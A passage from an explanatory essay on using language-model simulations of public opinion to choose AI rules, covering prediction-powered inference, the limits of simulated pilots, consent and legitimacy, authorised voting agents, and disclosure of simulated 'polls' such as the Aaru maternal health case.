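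In the simulation by Qiu's team, 100 personas started with varied opinions taken from an online debate forum and repeatedly consulted an adviser that summarised everyone's views. On all four topics, their opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale. The personas and the adviser were all the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, so this is weak evidence about people. The adviser may not have caused the convergence either, because Jang and colleagues' results show that personas can converge for reasons unrelated to what others tell them, and Qiu's team did not run a version in which the personas could not hear the adviser.

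The third test used more than 800,000 real conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. If a loop existed, this variety should start falling faster whenever a new version, trained on newer human data, replaced the old one. On their main measure, variety did start falling faster after all three updates they could study.

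Other results from the same data are mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the team followed the most active individuals and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People's questions to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs, since a user who stops asking about religion may have found a better source.

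None of this shows that a simulated public has endorsed a rule because the model behind it was trained on that rule. A developer could test for this by reusing the design of Collective Constitutional AI, which produced two models that differed only in their constitutions. It could run the same personas on both models and ask them to vote on the principles that the two constitutions don't share. If the personas on each model favoured that model's constitution, the difference in votes would measure the effect of training, since the personas would be identical. Using another company's model to simulate the public would avoid the most direct form of the problem, but companies train on much of the same text and may have adopted similar rules.

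Leike recognised that his process could not produce moral change by itself. He saw it as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", an old idea in AI safety that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together. Reaching that goal would require simulated people whose views progress over time. But Leike wanted to represent people who exist now, so he accepted that a developer has to wait for real people to change their values and then record new deliberations. He counted the delay as a drawback, because the system could not make moral progress faster than humans do.

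New recordings would also break the loop in which a model approves its own rules, since real people would be voting again. They would not remove every influence of the old rules, because by then many of the people recorded might have spent years using a chatbot that followed them. A developer could check for this influence by comparing regular users with people who rarely use chatbots, although the two groups would probably have differed in their views of AI from the start.

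## Deciding what simulated answers may be used for

A simulation that is too inaccurate to replace people can still help an organiser who is asking people anyway. The most cautious approach is to base the result on real answers and use simulated ones only to make it more precise.

### Adding simulated answers to a survey

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small number of real answers with a large number of predicted ones. Suppose an organiser asks 500 randomly chosen people whether a chatbot should decline to give its opinion on abortion, and 60% say yes. A model then uses the same people's age, education and other details to predict their answers, and it predicts that 75% will say yes, which is 15 points too high. The model also predicts the answers of 100,000 other people from the same population,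 and 72% of those predictions are yes. Subtracting the 15-point error gives an estimate of 57%.

The simulated figure is 3 points higher for the 500 than for the larger group. This suggests that the 500 happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people who say yes, and the method corrects for that. The model's bias cancels out because it affects both simulated figures equally. Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that the predictions can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, provided both groups represent the same population.

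If the predictions are poor, the 3-point correction may be mostly noise. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ:

estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average for the larger group − simulated average for the people surveyed)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 applies the whole correction. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between people's real answers and the model's predictions for the same people. If ρ is 0.5 in this example, the best weight is about 0.57 and the estimate is 58.3%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers,

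variance = human-only variance × (1 − ρ²)

An organiser can read this as a larger sample. The last column of the table assumes that real and simulated answers vary equally.

| Correlation | What 500 real people are worth with the best weight | With the whole correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 980 | 833 |

Correlations of 0.5 are probably optimistic for a new question about AI. The average was 0.20 in the 19 studies of digital twins described earlier. Wei and Zhu tried the method on 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from two large US surveys, using census records of more than 3 million people as the larger group. The best language model added the equivalent of 2.8% more respondents on the opinion questions, or 14 people in a survey of 500. Conventional statistical models trained on past answers added up to 7.5%.

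But those conventional models need earlier answers to the same question, and nobody has years of data on whether chatbots should discuss abortion. A language model can make predictions without such data. When Wei and Zhu had models predict how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. This is a favourable case, because health is easier to guess from someone's age and income than a view about chatbots is.

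The savings are small at realistic correlations. An organiser who wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points normally needs about 385 people. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce that to 370, saving 15 interviews, but the organiser would have to explain a more complicated method to the public. A correlation of 0.5 would save 96 interviews.

A survey of 100,000 personas and no real people would have a margin of error of only 0.3 points by the usual formula, even if the model were wrong by 12 points, the average error Pew found. A random sample of just 11 real people is also wrong by about 12 points on average when opinion on a yes/no question is evenly divided. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the margin of error is wide enough to reflect the model's errors on questions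 with known results. The limit also indicates how many real respondents the model can stand in for.

### Where the correction fails

Prediction-powered inference helps least with small groups, where organisers most need extra precision. If a group makes up 5% of a sample of 500, the organiser has to estimate the best weight from only 25 people, and the estimate may be so poor that the correction makes the result worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when answers and predictions follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between them is above 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of real people. For 25 people that threshold is 0.21, just above the average correlation for the digital twins. Even a correlation of 0.5 would at best make the 25 people's answers as informative as those of 33 people, and reduce the margin of error from 20 points to 17.

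The correction also applies only to the question and date for which the organiser has real answers. If the organiser measures a 15-point error in January and opinion shifts by June, it has to ask people again. It cannot assume that the model has the same error on a different question, such as one about chatbots and religion.

Wei and Zhu add that the method does not correct for people who refuse to take part. If those who distrust AI hang up on the interviewer, the average of the real answers will be wrong, and so will the corrected average. Generated participants cause another problem, because if a chatbot wrote some of the 500 "real" answers, those answers may resemble the model's predictions and make the correlation look higher than it is. The organiser would then give the simulation more weight because the human sample was contaminated.

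*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses how to divide a fixed number of human answers among questions before collecting any. Its principle is to ask more people the questions where the model predicts badly. This changes little at realistic correlations between the model's predictions and people's answers. With 1,000 answers to divide between a question where the correlation is 0.5 and another where it is 0.1, the best split is about 465 for the first and 535 for the second. An even split would be almost as good and easier to defend.

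The number of human answers needed to make a simulation safe to use differs from case to case. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists what it depends on, including the response rate, how much opinion varies and which subgroup the organiser wants to know about.

### Trying out questions and finding arguments

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory work, such as piloting a questionnaire, from research meant to confirm a claim about people. They argue that simulations suit exploratory work because the researcher later tests the idea with humans. A match between model and humans in one study doesn't guarantee a match in the next, so confirming a claim about people requires human data and a statistical correction.

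A simulated pilot can catch a question that asks two things at once or leaves out an obvious answer, and the organiser can confirm the fault by rereading the question. The pilot is much less reliable for showing whether a change of wording affects people's answers. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none. Suppose that 10 out of 20 possible wordings of an AI rule change how people vote. A model with both of those rates would flag about eight of those ten, along with about eight of the ten that have no effect.

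Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and human answers to see whether models could speed up the design of open-ended survey questions. They gave their conclusion in the title, *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*. Simulated respondents also rarely admit that they are unsure, so a simulated pilot will tend to miss questions that real people don't understand. Having ten real people read the questions aloud and explain their answers would be a better way to find those questions.

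Using simulated answers to find arguments is safer, because real participants can judge an argument regardless of its source. If a persona's answer includes the argument that a chatbot's silence on abortion might push a teenager towards a worse source, the organiser can put that argument to a mini-public. The organiser should leave out any personal story that came with it, because an invented teenager's experience isn't evidence.

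The organiser can't tell from the simulation which arguments are missing. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites evidence that models summarising a large set of texts capture the common points and miss rare but important ones, such as a minority's warning that a policy would seriously harm it. The paper is discussing summaries of public submissions, but a simulated debate could easily have the same weakness. An organiser should therefore collect arguments from real people first and use the model to add to the list. The organiser can estimate what the model misses by asking it for arguments on a question that a real panel has recently discussed in private, then counting how many of the panel's arguments it leaves out.

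### If the simulation were accurate

If a model could correctly predict every citizen's vote on the abortion rule, a developer might ask why it should still hold the vote.

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people are not bound by an agreement they would have made but didn't. He was responding to John Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. If the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable, a buyer has no right to take it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the farmer has not agreed to anything just because a model correctly predicts that he would. Until he votes, he can change his mind, stay at home, or refuse to answer because he thinks a company has no business deciding this.

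Predicted agreement still has some value. Neuman (2026) notes in *Justice After Identity* that Rawls used his imaginary agreement to test whether principles were fair, and never claimed that anybody had made it. A developer could likewise use an accurate simulation to test a rule before adopting it, and would have a good reason to drop the rule if most people would hate it. But a prediction of 60% support would not mean that anyone had given the developer permission, including the 60%.

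Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly distinguishes between a system that performs well and one that somebody has authorised. He discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. He argues that such a body can make a company's decisions fairer and better explained without showing why the company should have so much power over public debate. A simulated public has the same limitation, and it includes no real people who could question that power.

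Abiri calls a power legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is exercised rightfully. Simulated votes would be legitimate in this sense if most people came to accept them, which an organiser could check by asking a random sample. Dworkin's objection would remain, because someone who accepts the method in general may still have been assigned a vote without knowing it.

People also need a way to object to how a process represents them. A blind member of a real panel can tell the others that she wants something different from what they assume. When a developer simulates blind users, actual blind users may never learn what views the simulation attributed to them. Abiri recommends a right to an impartial review that has published deadlines and can change the rule as well as the individual decision. A developer could offer this right for a simulation if it published the personas and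 their answers for each group.

Lazar and Manuali set accuracy aside and still find several problems with using models to stand in for voters. People who lose a majority vote can see how the organiser counted the votes, which gives them a reason to accept the result. They can't inspect a model's prediction in the same way. On some views of democracy, taking part in politics is also valuable in itself. And people who argue face to face with opponents sometimes change their minds, whereas a model trained on last year's survey keeps their opinions fixed.

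Accountability is easier to repair. If nobody is responsible for a simulated decision, the developer can make a named executive responsible and require the executive to explain the choice of model and approve the result in writing.

Critics also object that the sponsor picks the model and the prompts. With today's models this is the strongest practical objection, because in the Korean study a change of format turned 12% support for renewable energy into 94%. The objection would disappear if all simulations were perfectly accurate, since they would all give the same result, but outsiders could confirm their accuracy only by asking real people. The objection from consent doesn't depend on errors, so it will matter more as the models improve.

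### How the alternatives compare

The comparison so far has been between simulation and a vote open to everyone, but AI developers rarely hold such votes. Company staff now decide most of these questions, and they may decide better if they look at a simulated result first. They can do this without pretending that the public consented, but it becomes a problem if the company describes the result as public approval.

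What simulated answers may be used for also depends on the stakes. Lazar and Manuali say that equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses force than when a company sets conversational norms for a chatbot, and they see little harm in using models to help the public design chatbots. They surveyed work from the first year or so after GPT-4's release, when the rules mostly concerned what a chatbot should write. Developers now also write rules about what AI agents may do without asking and whether a model should accept being switched off. An organiser could reasonably accept a simulation as guidance on how formal a chatbot's tone should be, but insist on consulting real people about agents' permissions and shutdown.

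Neuman defends a larger role for models. He suggests that a language model might offer a "view from everywhere", because it has learned from people of many classes, races and religions but belongs to none of these groups. It could then advise people on what is fair, although he doesn't expect them to let it decide. He also warns that developers may have trained models to sound calm and inclusive, which can hide disagreement. Even if he is right about the potential, his argument supports using a model as an adviser, not as a measure of public opinion, because an impartial adviser should sometimes disagree with the majority.

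Critics of simulation will find it harder to answer the reply that most citizens never sit in a mini-public either. Frazier's proposed council would seat 100 Americans for two years at a time. Over 50 years, 2,500 people would serve, or about one in 100,000 adults, and everyone else would live with AI constitutions chosen by strangers.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has argued that giving mini-publics the power to decide would require other citizens to defer to them blindly. The members learn and discuss, and may end up with views that other citizens don't share. Those citizens did not elect the members and can't remove them. Lafont wants mini-publics to inform and challenge the wider public debate, and to leave decisions to institutions that every citizen can influence. If the lack of individual consent were enough to rule out a simulated public, it would also rule out a binding mini-public.

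Unlike a simulation, a mini-public can give every citizen an equal chance of a seat. Its members can reject the organiser's question, tell a journalist that the briefing was biased, and explain their vote to their neighbours. They also have to live under the rule they choose. A model can generate a persona's protest, but only the organiser will see it unless the organiser publishes it. A mini-public therefore has a better claim to decide than a simulation, though a weaker one than a vote open to everyone. A company that wants a mini-public's decision to count as the public's should explain who gave the mini-public that authority.

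No group of people could make millions of small decisions one by one, but people can authorise a procedure for making them. For example, a mini-public could adopt a rule on abortion and agree that a simulation may settle individual cases under it for a year, much as a legislature lets an agency apply a law. Real people would then have approved the use of the simulation, and could withdraw their approval.

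They would need to monitor how it was going. Real people could recheck 385 cases chosen at random, but if one case in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be about a 68% chance that the sample included no such cases. Users would therefore also need a complaints procedure for reporting these rare errors.

### Agents that people authorise and can correct

A developer could also offer each participant an agent, a model that votes on their behalf, shows them how it voted and lets them change any vote. If the farmer agreed to this, his agent would not be a generated participant, because nobody would present its votes as his own work. It would also differ from a simulated public, in which no real person is responsible for each vote.

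Lazar and Manuali describe early versions of software agents that act for citizens in politics, including one in which researchers trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to predict individuals' political preferences. They accept that such an agent might follow a citizen's wishes more faithfully than a politician does, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they doubt that people can develop civic skills by delegating politics to software, and they note that the agent's owner never has to face anyone who disagrees. These objections are weaker for someone who would otherwise not vote.

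Authorisation alone gives little protection, and it matters more whether people check their agents. The British service that sends automatic objections to housing projects, for example, has each resident's permission.

Suppose 1,000 people use agents to vote on a rule that 45% of them support, and the agents get 15% of the votes wrong. If the errors affect 15% of supporters and 15% of opponents, the count is 46.5% in favour and the rule still fails. But the agents may all run on one model that is biased towards yes. If every error turns a no into a yes, the count is 60% in favour, and the rule passes unless more than two-thirds of the 150 people whose votes were wrong notice and correct them.

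The organiser could avoid this by counting only votes that people have confirmed, or by publishing confirmed and unconfirmed votes separately. This is less convenient, but an agent can still save its owner time on a long list. Given 275 statements, it could vote provisionally on all of them and ask its owner about the 30 where it was least certain or the result was closest. It could also show the owner the best opposing argument before they confirm a vote, which would slightly ease the worry about never facing an opponent.

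People seem able to judge how a model represents them. In an experiment called "Generative Social Choice", a model wrote statements for participants, and 84% said that the one assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". A way to correct the agent matters most for the other 16%. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be pickier if more were at stake, and that people may approve of some generated statements because the wording is vague.

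Participants should also be free to choose whose model acts for them. A developer that supplied the agents for a vote on its own rules could influence the result without directly changing any votes.

### Which checks each use needs

In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes guidelines that he and his team wrote for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Under these guidelines, a party should first ask what the group is for. It should not use simulation to understand how voters make sense of politics. Whether it can use simulation to help choose a message or a position depends on how risky the decision is and how closely the personas resemble real voters. Simulation is acceptable for internal brainstorming, but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

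The same approach works for AI rules. The uses in the table run roughly from the least to the most consequential.

| Use of simulated answers | Checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire | Confirm each fault by reading the question, then test it on a few real people | Organiser |
| Looking for missing arguments | Collect real arguments first, remove invented experiences, ask affected groups what is missing | Real participants |
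| Making a survey more precise | Use a random sample and new answers to the same question, and publish the human-only result too | Real participants |
| Advising staff on likely opinion | Test the set-up on similar new questions, report the error for each group, ignore close results | Company staff, who say so |
| Shortlisting rules for a vote | Let participants restore rejected rules, and put some rejected rules to the vote | Real participants |
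| Applying an adopted rule to individual cases | Get real people's approval, with an end date, random rechecks and appeals | Real people set the rule and can end the arrangement |
| Voting through an authorised agent | Count confirmed votes, and let people choose the agent | The person who owns the vote |
| Adopting or changing a rule | Leave simulated votes out of the count | Real people |

Using a simulation to shortlist proposals can settle the outcome before anyone votes. Suppose an organiser has 275 proposed rules and lets a simulation choose 95 for people to vote on. A rule that matters to 5% of the population may get no simulated support, and then no real person sees it. To check the simulation's choices, the organiser could add 20 of the 180 rejected rules to the ballot at random. But even if none of the 20 did well, the other 160 could include more than 20 that would have. A right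 to restore rejected rules protects minorities better, as long as restoring one takes only a handful of people.

Staff who use a simulation for advice need to know how wrong it usually is on that kind of question. With errors as large as Pew's, a simulated majority of 58% doesn't show whether most real people agree. A result of 90% is more informative, though simulated groups often agree more than real ones do. If staff can't decide without knowing the true figure, they should run a survey.

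The last row rules out simulated votes even when the simulation has passed every test. Adding votes from an accurate simulation won't change the result, so the organiser loses nothing by leaving them out, and votes from an inaccurate one could make the result wrong. Simulated votes would save money only if they replaced asking people, and the cost of asking is small for a rule that millions of users will live under.

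### Disclosure

In March 2026, Axios reported on a maternal health "poll" that was an Aaru simulation commissioned by Heartland Forward. According to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), the reported findings included that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 43.6% understood that the US rate was higher than in similar countries. The article looked like any other report on a poll. Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification, according to an essay by Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht, reprinted in The Straits Times as *It's called 'silicon sampling' and it's going to ruin public opinion polling*.

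Heartland Forward disclosed the method at the bottom of its *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), explaining that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". But it called the result a poll in the title and described simulation as a way to expand the small dataset that a traditional poll collects. A hurried reader could easily have mistaken the result for a very large survey. The release reported support for paid maternity leave as 79.2%, which is more precise than any simulation of opinion has been shown to be.

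Heartland Forward also called Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate". Weatherby and Recht point out that Aaru's simulation on the eve of the 2024 presidential election predicted a narrow win for Kamala Harris. Neither a narrow miss in a close election nor a seller's reputation is strong evidence about a method's accuracy. Readers would need to see how far Aaru's figures were from real answers to comparable health questions.

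A disclosure is easily lost when it is separate from the figures. In this episode, the sponsor put it at the end of a document and a reporter copied only the numbers, so readers of the article never saw it. An organiser can prevent this by putting the warning in the same sentence as the figure, as in "A language model predicts that 58% of Americans would support this rule; we did not ask any of them." The organiser should also avoid the words "poll", "survey" and "respondents" for anything that involved no people.

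Professional rules for pollsters are a useful starting point for the rest. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US body for the profession, has long expected its members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions, how they found the respondents, how many took part and when. For a simulation, the number of people who took part is zero, and the organiser should state it. It should also publish:

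- the model and version, and the date it ran
- where the personas came from, and the full prompts
- the results from every set-up it tried
- the average error on similar questions that real people answered, including for small groups
- what the organiser used the result for, and who made the decision

An organization that reports simulated answers should not publish a margin of error based on the number of personas. If it combines simulated and human answers into one estimate, it should give the human-only result first, then the adjusted result and the number of real people both are based on.

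Some survey professionals want stricter limits. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still depends on high-quality human data. FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls, excludes any result that includes AI-generated respondents, even when a company has mixed them with real interviews. Read strictly, its policy might also exclude prediction-powered inference, even though that method's margin of error depends on human answers. But the rule is easy to apply, and an aggregator can't check how every company mixes human and generated answers. Mixing is also becoming easier, since the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels on one platform. An organiser that hires a panel should therefore ask for written confirmation that all its members are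 people.

A clearly labelled simulation can still influence the public it imitates. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about leaders learning from AI what the public thinks and then repeating it back to the public. If a developer announced before a vote that 70% of simulated citizens supported its abortion rule, some real voters might consider the question settled. The developer should keep any simulated result private until voting closes, then publish it with the vote result so that everyone can compare them.
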